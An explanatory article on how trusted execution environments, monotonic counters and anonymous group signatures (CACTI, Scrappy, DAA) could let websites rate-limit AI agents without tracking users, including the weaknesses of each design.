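# Using attested hardware counters to limit how often AI agents act on a website

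## What protected hardware can prove to a website

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer's processor that runs a program isolated from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and can prove to a remote party which program it is running. Intel and AMD build TEEs into processors for PCs and servers, and many smartphones have one based on a design called ARM TrustZone. *CACTI* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2020) proposes using TEEs to spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep programs out. A program in the TEE would count how often the machine has acted on a given website and sign a statement that the count is below the site's limit, without revealing whose machine it is.

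Sites might also use the same statements to limit AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions on websites for a user or operator. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, reported in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is now automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part of that traffic. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) point out in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft for an internet standard, that a site may welcome automated visits as long as they stay within some rate. For example, a ticket seller may welcome an agent that buys two seats but object to one that reloads the page fifty times a second.

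### Why sites struggle to count agents

Most agents run in the data centres of an agent platform, a company that operates agents for many users at once. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the problems this causes for websites. A person ordering a pizza might click five times, once every ten seconds, while an agent could make the same five requests in a second. Thousands of agents send requests from a small range of network addresses and run the same software on the same kind of hardware, so a site has few ways to tell them apart. If one of them misbehaves, the site can block the whole platform, but this also blocks users whose agents did nothing wrong.

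A cap on the platform as a whole does not solve this. An April 2026 version of the draft standard *Anonymous Bot Authentication* notes that a platform may have a great many subscribers of whom only a few visit a given site. A cap sized for all the subscribers would let one of those few flood the site. A limit per agent or per user would work, but the obvious way to set one is to attach a lasting label to each user, which can also be used to track people.

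The oldest of three rough substitutes that sites have used is to count requests per network address. But *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, reports that hundreds or even thousands of users may share one IPv4 address, because mobile carriers and privacy services assign the same address to many customers. In an example from Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a site that allows each client 10 requests per second tries to correct for this by allowing 100 from an address it believes to be shared. The higher limit is a guess, and a single agent behind the address can use all 100. Someone who rents many addresses also gets a separate allowance for each one.

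Accounts are a better unit, at least where they are expensive to create, but often they aren't. A University of Cambridge team found that over the year to July 2025, the average price of an SMS verification, the text-message check platforms use to block fake accounts, was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At those averages, verifying ten thousand accounts would cost about $1,000 in the United Kingdom and $49,000 in Japan. An account also gives the site a lasting label that a privacy-minded visitor would like to withhold.

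The remaining option is CAPTCHAs. Nakatsuka and colleagues argue that these have largely failed to tell people from machines and survive mainly because they slow programs down and cost the programs' operators money. That cost has long been low. Porcelli (2026) recounts in *Clear Human Web* that by 2010 operators could pay people to solve the puzzles for as little as one dollar per thousand. AI models increasingly solve them instead. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *HLL*, and the best solved 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages. Models did worse under more realistic conditions, but stronger models have come out since.

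Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* describes the tradeoff as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two." The web is decentralized and anonymous by default, so a client that a site has blocked can come back under another name. Logins add accountability but remove anonymity. Keeping a count inside protected hardware is an attempt to provide both, but it makes the system less decentralized because a few manufacturers decide whose device is genuine. Cloudflare argues that the web should stop pursuing this approach if attestation from specific manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

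### What the hardware does

Nakatsuka and colleagues list four functions of a typical trusted execution environment (TEE), of which the basic one is isolated execution. Other software on the machine can call the protected program only at fixed entry points and cannot read or change its data. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the TEE on which the CACTI prototype runs, the protected program is called an enclave. It runs inside an ordinary application, and the processor encrypts the enclave's data whenever it leaves the chip, which protects it even against someone tapping the wires between processor and memory. The trusted boundary, the line between what the protected hardware controls and everything else, is therefore the edge of the processor package. The disk, screen, keyboard and network are outside it.

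Remote attestation is the function that matters most to a website. The hardware signs a statement that proves to the website that the hardware is genuine and which code it is running.

An enclave can keep data across restarts through sealed storage. It encrypts the data with a key that the chip derives for that enclave alone, or for enclaves from the same developer, and stores the encrypted file on the ordinary disk. The machine's owner cannot read the file or alter it undetected, but can replace it with an older copy, which is called rollback. Suppose a site allows ten posts a day, and the enclave saves its count after each one. The owner copies the file after the third post, lets an agent make seven more, and then restores the copy. Because the copy is authentic, the enclave accepts it and allows another seven posts.

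A monotonic counter closes this gap. It is a number that can only go up, kept in storage that resists rollback. Each time the enclave saves its tally, it also raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. If the counter stood at 103 after the third post, it stands at 110 after the tenth. When the enclave opens the file saved after the third post, it finds 103 inside, compares that with the hardware's 110, and rejects the file. SGX let each enclave use up to 256 such counters. TEEs in general have few, because the counters take up rollback-resistant storage, and the shortage of that storage is why they are needed.

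### One attestation, step by step

A website may want to know whether a visitor's machine runs a particular counting program. *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder* (Jackson, 2017) describes in detail how SGX proved which program a machine was running, at a time when Intel checked every proof itself.

As the enclave loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program's code, initial data and memory layout. Intel calls this hash the measurement, and changing a single instruction would change it. The website sends a fresh random number so that nobody can pass off a recording of an earlier attestation as a new one.

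The enclave then requests a report from the processor. The processor fills in the measurement and the platform's security level, so the enclave cannot misstate them. The enclave may add its own data, typically a public key it has just generated. The processor authenticates the report with a secret key that only one other enclave on the same chip can obtain, so only that enclave can verify the report.

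The neighbour is the quoting enclave, a program that Intel supplies. Nakatsuka (2023) explains in *Enhancing System Security and Privacy with Trusted Hardware Components* that this enclave verifies the local report and signs it with the machine's attestation key, producing a quote that a remote party can check. Ordinary software on the machine then sends the quote to the website. Nobody needs to trust that software, because it can withhold the quote but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

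In the arrangement Jackson describes, the website could not verify the quote alone. The quoting enclave encrypted the quote for Intel, and the website forwarded it to Intel's service, which checked the signature, checked that the machine was not on a list of compromised machines, and returned a signed result. The website itself had to compare the measurement with that of the program it expected. If the measurements matched and the report included a public key, the website could accept later messages signed with the matching private key as coming from the same enclave, without a new quote for each message.

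This trust starts at the factory, where Intel burns two secret keys into each SGX chip. Intel keeps a copy of one so that the chip can identify itself to Intel's servers and obtain its attestation key. It promises to erase all its records of the other.

Unlike SGX, ARM TrustZone divides a whole device into two worlds. The everyday operating system and its apps run in the normal world, while a small separate system runs in the secure world, with memory and peripherals that the hardware keeps the normal world from accessing. Programs in the secure world share it with whatever else the device maker has put there, and an outside developer would usually need the maker's cooperation to install a counting program. TrustZone also has no fixed counterpart to the SGX chain from measurement to quote. What the maker has built on top of TrustZone determines whether a phone can attest to anything, what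 the attestation covers and who vouches for the signing key. A website that accepts TrustZone devices therefore has to rely on each manufacturer's own scheme.

### Genuine but unnamed

If each chip signed its quotes with its own ordinary key, websites could use that key like a serial number to link the chip's activity across sites. Group signatures avoid this by giving all members of a group one public key but each member a different private key, so a valid signature shows only that some member made it. A good scheme also provides unlinkability, which means an outsider can't feasibly tell whether two signatures came from the same member. In the classic version, a group manager admits members and can, if necessary, open a signature to see who made it.

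Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) adapted group signatures to security chips and removed the ability to open a signature to identify its signer. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the scheme Intel chose for SGX, extends DAA with better ways to expel a member. When a chip joins an EPID group, it picks a random membership key and sends Intel only a disguised form of it. Intel certifies the key without learning it, so Intel cannot sign in the chip's name. If a member misbehaves, Intel can put one of the offending signatures on a list, and from then on every signer must prove that its key did not produce any signature on the list. The misbehaving member cannot prove this, so it is excluded without anyone having to identify the machine.

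This protects privacy well enough, but a site that wants to limit rates cannot tell whether a thousand unlinkable signatures came from a thousand machines or from one. SGX's version of EPID addressed this by having each signature cover a value called a basename. A random basename made the quote fully anonymous. With a fixed basename that belonged to one website, that site could recognise repeated signatures by the same chip, but they were not linkable to the chip's signatures elsewhere. Jackson notes that sites could use the fixed form to follow returning visitors and to catch one machine posing as many. The alternative is to keep every signature unlinkable and have the device do the counting, as CACTI does.

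An EPID signer could be less anonymous in practice than the size of its group suggested. A full group held between one million and a few million chips, but Intel sorted the groups by processor model and security level, and a website learned which group a visitor belonged to. Jackson points out that a small or medium-sized site would rarely see two customers from the same group, so the group alone could come close to identifying a visitor there. Intel also took part in every attestation, so no site could check a quote without Intel's servers. Intel justified this partly on privacy grounds, since a malicious site could otherwise abuse the lists of expelled members to unmask visitors.

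Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* says SGX now supports only one kind of remote attestation, which uses ordinary digital signatures (ECDSA). Companies can now verify quotes on their own premises, which removes the dependence that Jackson complained of. The new system also removes EPID's anonymity, and Intel lists preventing platform anonymity "where it is not permitted" among the reasons to use it. According to Intel, some of its server chips, such as the third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, never supported EPID. Intel has also withdrawn SGX from its consumer processors, and it expects to end updates of its SGX software for Windows by the end of 2026.

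A design that must prove a device is genuine without identifying it has to add the anonymity itself. Usually, a trusted party checks the attestation once and then gives the enclave an anonymous signing key. CACTI already worked this way in 2020, so the end of EPID attestation does not make it unworkable, but its privacy now depends on whoever runs that check.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

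An attestation by itself supports the claims that a visitor's chip is genuine and that a certain program runs on it. It does not establish that a person is present or that a particular agent made the request.

A site can verify that a chip is genuine by tracing its key back to the manufacturer, but this does not show how many such chips the visitor owns. Nakatsuka and colleagues accept that a user may operate several machines and rely on the cost of hardware to keep the number down. Porcelli similarly notes that the anonymous tokens that let Apple devices skip CAPTCHAs attest only the device. The measurement identifies the program's code exactly but does not show that the code is any good. Jackson describes enclaves as software that can run in a trusted place, and warns against thinking of the software itself as trusted. Somebody still has to read the source code, confirm that it counts accurately,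 and tie it to the measurement in the quote.

To show that a person is present, the hardware needs a protected connection to something a person can touch. Android's Protected Confirmation is an early example of this on phones, and Nakatsuka describes small security tokens with a button or touch sensor for the same purpose. Ordinary software cannot fake the press, but Nakatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that a programmable USB gadget posing as a mouse can defeat some versions. This evidence is of limited use for agents, because agents are meant to let their users be elsewhere, and a person who does press the button may be doing so on an agent's behalf.

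Nothing in the attestation sequence proves that a particular agent made the request, which is what a site would most like to know. The AI model may run in one data centre, the browser it controls in another, and the enclave on a laptop at the user's home. Ordinary software outside the trusted boundary asks the enclave for a signature, and the enclave cannot detect whether an agent, a simple script or a person triggered the request. The CACTI design does not assume that a client and its TEE are strongly bound to each other, and it leaves out of scope a malicious client that uses the genuine TEEs of many other machines. That was a defensible choice for a replacement for CAPTCHAs, which people can also pay others to solve. It is harder to accept in a limit on agents, because the site wants to count one agent's actions and the chip can count only signature requests, whatever their source.

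## How a counter inside the device yields an anonymous rate-proof

CACTI moves the counting from the website to the visitor's machine. It produces what Nakatsuka and colleagues call a rate-proof, a signed statement that the number of recent actions by the client is within a threshold chosen by the site, and that the client's TEE has recorded the current action. If the TEE didn't record each action, a client could collect any number of proofs without its count increasing.

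The exchange replaces a CAPTCHA. When a client asks for a protected page or submits a form, the site sends back the current time, the name of a list and a threshold, which consists of a start time and a count, *k*. The client passes these to its TEE, which keeps a list of timestamps under that name, one for each earlier action. The TEE counts the timestamps from the start time onwards and compares the total with *k*. It also checks that the new timestamp is later than every timestamp on the list. If both checks succeed, the TEE adds the new timestamp to the list and signs a rate-proof, which the client sends to the site. If either check fails, the TEE signs nothing and leaves the list unchanged.

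The site supplies the time because the enclave has no calendar clock. Cen and Zhang explain in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* that SGX's own time service reports only the seconds elapsed since a reference point, so an enclave that needs the calendar time has to get it from a remote server. In CACTI that server is the website, which has no reason to misstate the time in the client's favour. The client can't substitute an easier threshold or another time without the site detecting it, because the rate-proof includes a hash of the request the TEE answered, which the site can compare with the request it sent.

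### A limit counted from noon

Suppose a ticket site allows five searches an hour without a CAPTCHA and starts counting at the top of each hour. An agent on a user's laptop has searched at 11:20, 11:48, 12:03, 12:10, 12:22 and 12:35. At 12:40 it searches again, and the site sends the timestamp 12:40, the start time 12:00 and the count 5. The enclave ignores the two searches before noon and counts four since then. It adds 12:40 to the list and signs a rate-proof.

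The agent tries once more at 12:50. The enclave now finds five searches since noon and refuses, so the site shows a CAPTCHA.

Whether the enclave really should refuse at 12:50 depends on which page of the paper a programmer follows. In their outline of the idea, Nakatsuka and colleagues have the TEE check that the list holds "*k* or fewer" timestamps since the start time. In their detailed steps, the number has to be "less than" *k*. Both wordings survive in Nakatsuka's 2023 dissertation. The enclave counts before it adds the new timestamp, so the looser wording lets through one action more than *k*:

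| Request at | Count since noon if the rule is "less than 5" | Result | Count since noon if the rule is "5 or fewer" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:40 | 4 | proof | 4 | proof |
| 12:50 | 5 | refusal | 5 | proof |
| 12:55 | 5 | refusal | 6 | refusal |

One extra action hardly matters to a site that allows a hundred searches, but it matters a good deal for online petitions, which Nakatsuka and colleagues suggest as another use for rate-proofs. If a petition site set *k* to 1, expecting the strict rule, and the enclave applied the loose one, the site would accept two signatures from each device. If the site set *k* to 0, expecting the loose rule, an enclave applying the strict one would never sign a rate-proof. The site and the enclave must therefore use the same rule. The detailed steps are the more natural reading, since under them *k* is the number of actions the site permits.

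The site also decides how its window moves. If the start time stays at noon until one o'clock and then jumps to one o'clock, an agent can make five searches just before the hour and five just after, for a total of ten in a few minutes. To prevent this, the site can set the start time to one hour before each request. The agent in the example would then get its next proof at 13:04, when the search at 12:03 has dropped out of the window and only four remain. The enclave can support either policy because it stores the time of each action, not just the total.

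The CACTI prototype can produce at most one proof per second from a single list, however high the site sets its threshold, because it records time in whole seconds and requires each timestamp to be later than the last. This limit would affect an agent that sends several requests at once, but not a person browsing normally.

### Keeping the list honest on an ordinary disk

TEEs have too little protected memory to hold every list permanently. SGX enclaves on the machines Nakatsuka and colleagues considered shared about 128 megabytes. CACTI therefore stores its timestamps unencrypted in an ordinary database on disk, where the machine's owner can read and edit everything. The design aims only to ensure that the enclave detects any edit.

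It does this first with a hash chain. The enclave hashes the first timestamp, then hashes the result together with the second timestamp, and continues in this way down the list. If H is the hash function and t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on are the timestamps, then

H₀ = H(t₀), H₁ = H(H₀, t₁), and in general Hₙ₊₁ = H(Hₙ, tₙ₊₁).

The latest value depends on all the timestamps before it and their order, and nobody can feasibly find a different list that produces the same value. The database also stores the intermediate values so the enclave doesn't have to start from the first visit each time.

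For the 12:40 request, the laptop's ordinary software gives the enclave the four timestamps since noon, the last one before noon (11:48), and the chain value from just before 11:48. The enclave hashes the timestamps in order, starting from that chain value. If the result matches the latest value it has stored for the list, the timestamps are authentic.

The 11:48 entry doesn't count towards the limit, but it is needed to stop a client from leaving out the earliest searches that do. A client could try to hide the 12:03 search by starting from the chain value that already includes it and presenting only the later timestamps. The hashes would still produce the correct final value. The enclave therefore requires the first timestamp to be earlier than the start time, and it rejects this list because the list begins at 12:10. If the client leaves out a timestamp from the middle or the end, the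 hashes produce the wrong value.

The enclave now needs a trustworthy record of the latest chain value for each list. CACTI protects all these values against rollback with one hardware counter. Sealing each value separately would require a counter for each, but SGX allows an enclave only 256, and a user may visit more sites than that. CACTI instead joins the lists in a Merkle tree, which condenses many values into a single hash called the root. Each leaf of the tree is a hash of a list's name, its public key if it has one, and its latest chain value. The enclave hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only the root remains.

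With four lists *a* to *d*, whose leaves are Mₐ, M_b, M_c and M_d, the calculation is

M_e = H(Mₐ, M_b), M_f = H(M_c, M_d), and root R = H(M_e, M_f).

To check list *b*, the enclave computes M_b from the timestamps and reads only two other values from the disk, Mₐ and M_f. It combines the three values and compares the result with the root. The number of values it must read grows slowly with the number of lists, and a tree of 4,096 lists needs only twelve.

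The enclave seals the root together with the current value of the hardware counter, so it can detect if someone restores an older copy of the files.

A client might also submit a quiet list's timestamps when asked about a busy list. This fails because each leaf includes the list's name, so combining the quiet list's timestamps with the busy list's name produces a leaf that isn't in the tree. The client might instead pretend that it has never visited the site and has no list for it. To prevent this, before starting any new list, the enclave requires the names and latest chain values of all existing lists, rebuilds the whole tree, and checks that the new list's name is absent. The work grows with the number of lists, but the enclave does it only on the first visit to a site.

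To keep the database from growing indefinitely, a site can ask the enclave to merge old entries into a total. If the ticket site prunes its list at noon, the enclave replaces 11:20 and 11:48 with the note "two before 12:00" and includes that note in the leaf. If the site later asks for the number of searches since 11:30, the enclave counts both, even though only the 11:48 search falls in that period. Pruning can therefore make the count too high but never too low, so a cheating client gains nothing from it.

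### The counter that guards the root

All of this depends on one hardware counter, which the CACTI prototype lacked. Nakatsuka and colleagues built the prototype with OpenEnclave, a development kit that gave no access to SGX's counters, so they left out the rollback protection. They wrote that a production version could easily include it.

The counter sits outside the processor's SGX circuitry. Cen and Zhang describe how a special Intel enclave keeps a table of counters and protects it using storage in a separate management engine, which is in the chipset and on some machines shares a package with the processor. That engine must therefore be trusted too. If the Intel enclave loses its pairing with the engine or finds the table damaged, it starts a new table, and every existing counter is lost. A CACTI enclave could not then tell whether its sealed root is current, and would have to stop signing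 until its owner enrolled the device again.

The counter is also unavailable on many systems. Intel stated in 2021 that it had removed the counter service from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit, and that server hardware doesn't have the service. The CACTI prototype ran on Linux, and most AI agents run on servers. Windows 10 kept the service, but only in software that Intel expects to stop updating by the end of 2026. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* mentions that some Linux operators instead use counters in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. CACTI isn't tied to SGX, so a TPM or another make of TEE might supply the counter, but the current design can't run with full rollback protection on an SGX server.

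Another difficulty is that the hardware limits how often the counter can be incremented. Nakatsuka and colleagues cite an SGX limit of 100 increments per period, where a period is either a power cycle or 24 hours. Joining the lists in a tree reduces the number of counters to one, but every accepted proof still changes the root and uses an increment. A machine with this limit could therefore produce roughly a hundred rate-proofs per period for all websites combined. That is enough for a person who wants to skip CAPTCHAs, but an agent comparing prices across a few hundred pages could use them all in one task without exceeding any site's threshold.

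### Why a third party enrols the device

A site has to know that a rate-proof comes from a genuine TEE. In 2020, a site that checked attestations itself would have had to register with Intel and follow a separate procedure for every other manufacturer. Some TEEs couldn't attest anonymously.

In CACTI, a provisioning authority verifies a device's attestation once, by whatever method the manufacturer requires, and then admits the device to a group. The device receives a private key, which it uses to sign rate-proofs as a member of that group. The authority publishes the group's public key, which sites can use to verify proofs from any make of device in the group. There can be several authorities, and each site chooses which ones to trust. Nakatsuka and colleagues imagine that hardware makers, non-profit organisations, or companies such as Google that already handle logins for other sites might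 run the authorities.

The authority learns that a genuine TEE running the CACTI program has enrolled. It may also require the owner to sign in to an account, which Nakatsuka and colleagues regard as a business decision for each authority. It does not learn the device's private key, because the device joins the group through EPID. The authority plays no part in later visits to websites. Even if a site gave it many rate-proofs, it couldn't work out which of its members had signed them. This protection is mathematical, so it holds even if the authority keeps its records.

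The original design used EPID for two purposes. An SGX device first used it to attest itself to the authority through Intel's service, then signed rate-proofs with a different EPID key issued by the authority. Intel closed its service in April 2025, but that service handled only the attestation. An authority could still issue its own EPID keys, and websites would still receive only anonymous signatures, although the authority could now recognise the machine at enrolment.

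These signatures conceal a client better when more devices belong to the same group. If an authority divided its members into many small groups, membership alone could come close to identifying a visitor, as Jackson found with Intel's own groups. Nakatsuka and colleagues encourage users to enrol with several authorities and pick one of their keys at random for each proof.

An owner who can't alter the lists can still delete them and start with a clean record. To prevent this, the enclave seals its private signing key in the same file as the root of the tree. Deleting the record therefore destroys the key, and the device can't sign again until it re-enrolls with the authority, which can limit how often a device does so.

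The site's limit therefore depends on how strictly the authority limits enrolment. Suppose a forum allows ten posts a week and the authority lets a device enrol once a day. An agent's operator could wipe the record and re-enrol every day, making seventy posts a week, each with a valid rate-proof. To enforce its limit, the authority must be able to recognise a returning device, through an account or something in the attestation, so enrolment can't be wholly anonymous. Each authority also sees only its own enrolments, so a device that has used up its allowance under one could start afresh under another that the site trusts, unless the two compare records. CACTI sets no rules for authorities on these points. A site that sets limits over long windows, such as a week or a month, would have to check each authority's policy before accepting its members.

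A dishonest authority could even issue keys to programs that don't count anything. Nakatsuka and colleagues suggest that authorities could run inside TEEs and attest to their own conduct, but they leave this to future work. Until then, a site's only protection against a dishonest authority is to stop accepting its proofs.

### What a site can find out by asking repeatedly

The enclave compares the count with the threshold, and the rate-proof shows the site only that the client was within that threshold. In the original CACTI protocol, the count never leaves the client's machine, although a later paper, *Scrappy* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024), summarises CACTI as signing the counter so that the server can check it.

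A site can still learn the count by asking more than once. In the example, before the search at 12:40, the enclave would refuse a threshold of 4 and accept a threshold of 5, so a site that tried both would know that the list held exactly four searches since noon. The enclave doesn't record refusals in the list, so the site could try many thresholds. By changing the start time as well, it could narrow down when the client had been active. An unusually high count, such as 387, might single out a client in a way that a count of four wouldn't. Nakatsuka and colleagues acknowledge that a site that knows the count could narrow the set of possible clients to those with the same count.

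Nakatsuka and colleagues also describe a more targeted version. A site could send one client many requests that its TEE accepts, each of which adds an entry, until the client's count is so high that hardly anyone else shares it. The site has to do this within a single session, because it cannot recognise the client in the next one. But the entries stay on the list, so the site could look for the unusual count later. They argue that several sites working together would do no better than one.

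Nakatsuka and colleagues consider both attacks easy to stop on the client's side. Client software can watch for sites that keep changing their thresholds and limit how many new entries it accepts from any one site. The prototype also includes a browser extension that, by default, informs the user of every request and waits for approval. It can show the site's name, the timestamp and the threshold. Since constant questions would tire people out, the researchers propose milder settings, for example asking only on the first visit to a site or only above a certain number of requests, and a setting that never asks.

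These defences suit a person at a screen better than an agent. An agent working while its user is away would have to rely on automatic rules, and the paper's experiments measure speed and data use and don't test whether such rules catch a prying site. The rules would also have to be set with care, because a site may have honest reasons to use several thresholds. CACTI explicitly lets a site apply different thresholds to different actions or to visitors it considers risky.

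A rate-proof also does not hide what a client reveals in other ways. The site still sees the network address the request came from. *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka et al., 2026), a newer anonymous rate limiter, leaves it to tools such as the Tor network to prevent tracking by address, and a CACTI user would also need such a tool.

### One list per site or one for the whole web

So far each site has had its own list, usually named after the site's web address. A site can attach a public key to its list and sign its requests. The enclave then rejects any request about that list that isn't signed with the matching private key, so other sites can neither query the list nor add to it. This check confirms that a request comes from the party that created the list, but it doesn't identify that party.

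CACTI also has a global list that any participating site may use. A proof over this list covers the client's total activity on all the sites that share it. An agent that posts one advertisement on each of a thousand forums would pass every forum's own check but fail a check against the global list. However, the global count doesn't distinguish between kinds of activity. An agent that looks at forty hotel sites to plan one holiday may have the same count as one that spams forty forums, and a site can't tell them apart from the proof. A site that checks the global list also learns something about the client's activity elsewhere, which it can't learn from its own list.

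When sites share a list, any one of them can use it to harm the client. A hostile site could add a timestamp from next year, and the enclave would then reject every genuine timestamp as too early. Nakatsuka and colleagues propose that the client's software refuse future timestamps. They also allow only the client's software to prune the global list, because a site could otherwise merge months of harmless visits into one large total that counted against the client everywhere.

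Because each timestamp must be later than the last, the global list could cause wrongful refusals even when every site is honest. If site A's clock runs three seconds behind site B's, an agent that moves from B to A within three seconds will be refused even if it is under its rate limit. Per-site lists avoid this because all their timestamps come from one party. They are the better fit for a site concerned with its own servers or tickets.

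### A proof that the client may decline to give

Nakatsuka and colleagues note that a rate-proof does not limit how often a client can perform an action. When the client's TEE reaches the threshold, it only stops producing proofs. The client can also choose not to use its TEE. In either case the site falls back on a CAPTCHA, as it would without CACTI. The researchers compare the system to an express checkout, which saves time for those who qualify while everyone else waits in the ordinary queue.

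This makes CACTI easy to introduce, because a site can adopt it without shutting out people with older computers, and a client refused by mistake only has to solve a puzzle. A client that cheats is no worse off than before and, as long as the proofs are sound, no better off, which is enough for a system meant to spare people CAPTCHAs.

How well the count limits agents depends on the fallback a site uses when an agent has no proof. The agent in the example had used its five searches by 12:40. If it can solve the CAPTCHA it receives at 12:50, it can keep searching by solving one CAPTCHA per search. Song and colleagues found that AI models now solve many CAPTCHAs, so lacking a proof may barely hinder an agent.

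A site can enforce a limit by turning away every client that doesn't present a rate-proof. Some of the other uses that Nakatsuka and colleagues propose seem to require this, such as letting a news site offer a limited number of free articles per month without relying on cookies, which readers can delete. But requiring proofs also excludes everyone whose device lacks a suitable TEE. In *STAR*, Akama and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of CACTI. They also object that verifying anonymous signatures takes sites far more computing than checking ordinary tokens, which becomes a problem when a flood of requests arrives.

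Between these extremes, the site could let clients without a proof continue at a much slower pace, or ask them to log in. Nakatsuka and colleagues expect sites to use CACTI alongside their existing defences and to adjust the thresholds according to what those defences detect. With each of these arrangements, the outcome depends less on the protected count and more on how well the site can handle clients without one.

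### What the design takes for granted

CACTI assumes that both clients and websites may cheat. A client may tamper with anything on its own machine outside the TEE, and websites may pool their data to track people. Nakatsuka and colleagues assume that all TEEs are "honest, benign and insubvertible" and exclude attacks that open up the chip or infer its secrets from side effects such as timing.

They also assume that each client has exactly one TEE, and they leave borrowed TEEs out of scope. Under these assumptions, they argue convincingly that a client can't forge a rate-proof. If the hardware counter is available, the enclave detects the mismatch that results when a client omits timestamps, supplies an old file or swaps lists.

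The assumption about the TEE matters most, because the whole record of a client's behaviour is stored on the client's own machine. Akama and colleagues make this their main criticism of CACTI in *Scrappy*. Someone who extracts the signing key from a single TEE can sign a rate-proof for every request without the enclave or its lists. The website can't detect this by counting, because the signatures are unlinkable and it has kept no count of its own.

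## Letting the site keep the count while the device proves it is unique

Akama and colleagues designed Scrappy to remove this weakness by having the website keep the record instead of the device. The device signs each request, and if it signs twice for the same site in the same period, both signatures contain the same recognisable part. The site keeps a list of the parts it has received and rejects any repeat. The researchers call each signature a rate-assuring proof, although the site needs its list as well as the proof to tell whether a client has already acted in that period.

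### Signing a site's name and a time window

Scrappy uses Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), in which two signatures from one device match only if they cover the same basename. Scrappy's basename is the website's name joined to a time window, so a device that signed for the window from 10:00 to 11:00 becomes unrecognisable again at 11:00.

The calculation behind this appears in Camenisch's *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (2007). The device holds a secret number *f* and computes

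N = ζ^f, where in Scrappy ζ = H(site name ‖ window).

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The device also proves that the group manager, which plays the same role as CACTI's provisioning authority, has certified this *f*. Anyone can calculate ζ, but it is infeasible to work out *f* from N or to tell whether two values of N with different ζ come from the same *f*. The same device, site and window always produce the same N, while the rest of the signature is randomized, so it differs each time. Newer chips use the same structure with elliptic-curve arithmetic.

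Camenisch had already suggested that a site could spot a compromised chip by noticing that the same N had arrived too many times, and that each site should use its own ζ and "change it with some frequency". Scrappy turns this into a rate limit by changing ζ with every time window and accepting each N only once.

In the main version of Scrappy, the device is a TPM, the security chip found in many PCs. It leaves the factory with a unique endorsement key and a certificate from the manufacturer. During setup, the TPM generates a signing key, and software on the PC sends the public half to the group manager along with the certificate. The manager verifies the certificate, checks that it hasn't already admitted a device with that certificate, and creates a credential for the signing key. It encrypts the credential so that only the holder of the endorsement key can read it. The manager knows which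 chips have joined, but it cannot tell which chip made a later signature.

When the client asks for a page, the site sends the current time window. It does this because many security devices have no clock, and a client whose clock was slightly off could be distinguished by the windows it signed. Software on the client checks that the window covers the present time and takes the site's name from the site's security certificate. It then searches its log for that pair of site and window. If the pair is not there, the TPM signs, and the software logs the pair and sends the signature.

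The site checks the window and looks for N in its log. If N is new and the signature is valid, the site adds N to the log and lets the client in. Once the window ends, the site can delete the log, because no signature for a later window can match an entry in it. The client also deletes its expired entries.

The client's log protects only the client, by preventing it from sending two signatures that the site could link. An agent's operator can erase the log and make the TPM sign again, but the site will reject the new signature. The site's log has to be complete, because if the site runs servers in several data centres that don't share a log, a device could use the same window once at each.

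### Two sites and two hours

Suppose an agent on a laptop visits a ticket site and a forum that both use one-hour windows. The letters in the table stand for the values of N.

| Request | Site | Window signed | N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Tickets | 10:00–11:00 | P | accepted |
| 10:20 | Forum | 10:00–11:00 | Q | accepted |
| 10:40 | Tickets | 10:00–11:00 | P | rejected |
| 11:02 | Tickets | 11:00–12:00 | R | accepted |
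| 11:15 | Forum | 11:00–12:00 | S | accepted |

Only the signatures from 10:05 and 10:40 match. If the two sites compared their logs, they would find four different values and could not tell whether one device or four had produced them. An unmodified client would not have sent a proof with the 10:40 request, because its log already contained the pair.

Fixed windows are a coarse limit. The agent could search at 10:59 and again at 11:00, then have to wait an hour. Akama and colleagues acknowledge that the wait may annoy users. The ticket site from the CACTI example allows five searches an hour, so it could set twelve-minute windows. But then an agent that needs five searches in a row would take most of an hour to finish.

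*Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system that offers a way round this. It used DAA to limit how many reports each user of a browser could send anonymously. The basename contains the time period and a number from 0 to *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of messages allowed. A user who sends more than *N* messages in that period has to reuse a number, and the two signatures then match. The client picks unused numbers in random order so that they don't reveal how many messages it has already sent. A message can also carry several signatures, such as one for a daily limit and one for an hourly limit. Scrappy does not include these features, but nothing in its cryptography rules them out.

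### Why the researchers chose DAA

Akama and colleagues write that a different tool fits the task best: periodic *k*-times anonymous authentication, which lets a user authenticate anonymously up to *k* times in each period. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) built an efficient version in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, using *n* for the limit. Each user has a secret seed and, in each period, *n* tokens numbered 0 to *n* − 1. The seed, the period and the token's number determine the token's serial number, which looks random to everyone else. The user proves that the serial number was correctly formed from a token number in that range, without revealing the token number or the seed. Each user has only *n* valid serial numbers per period, so any use beyond the *n*th has to repeat one.

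In this scheme, a repeat also identifies the cheat. With each token the user sends a tag

E = pk · F^R,

where pk is the user's public key, F is a secret value that belongs to that token, and R is a random number chosen by the site. One tag reveals nothing about pk. If the user shows the same token twice, the sites hold two tags with the same pk and F but different values of R. Dividing one tag by the other removes pk and lets them solve for F, which in turn gives them pk.

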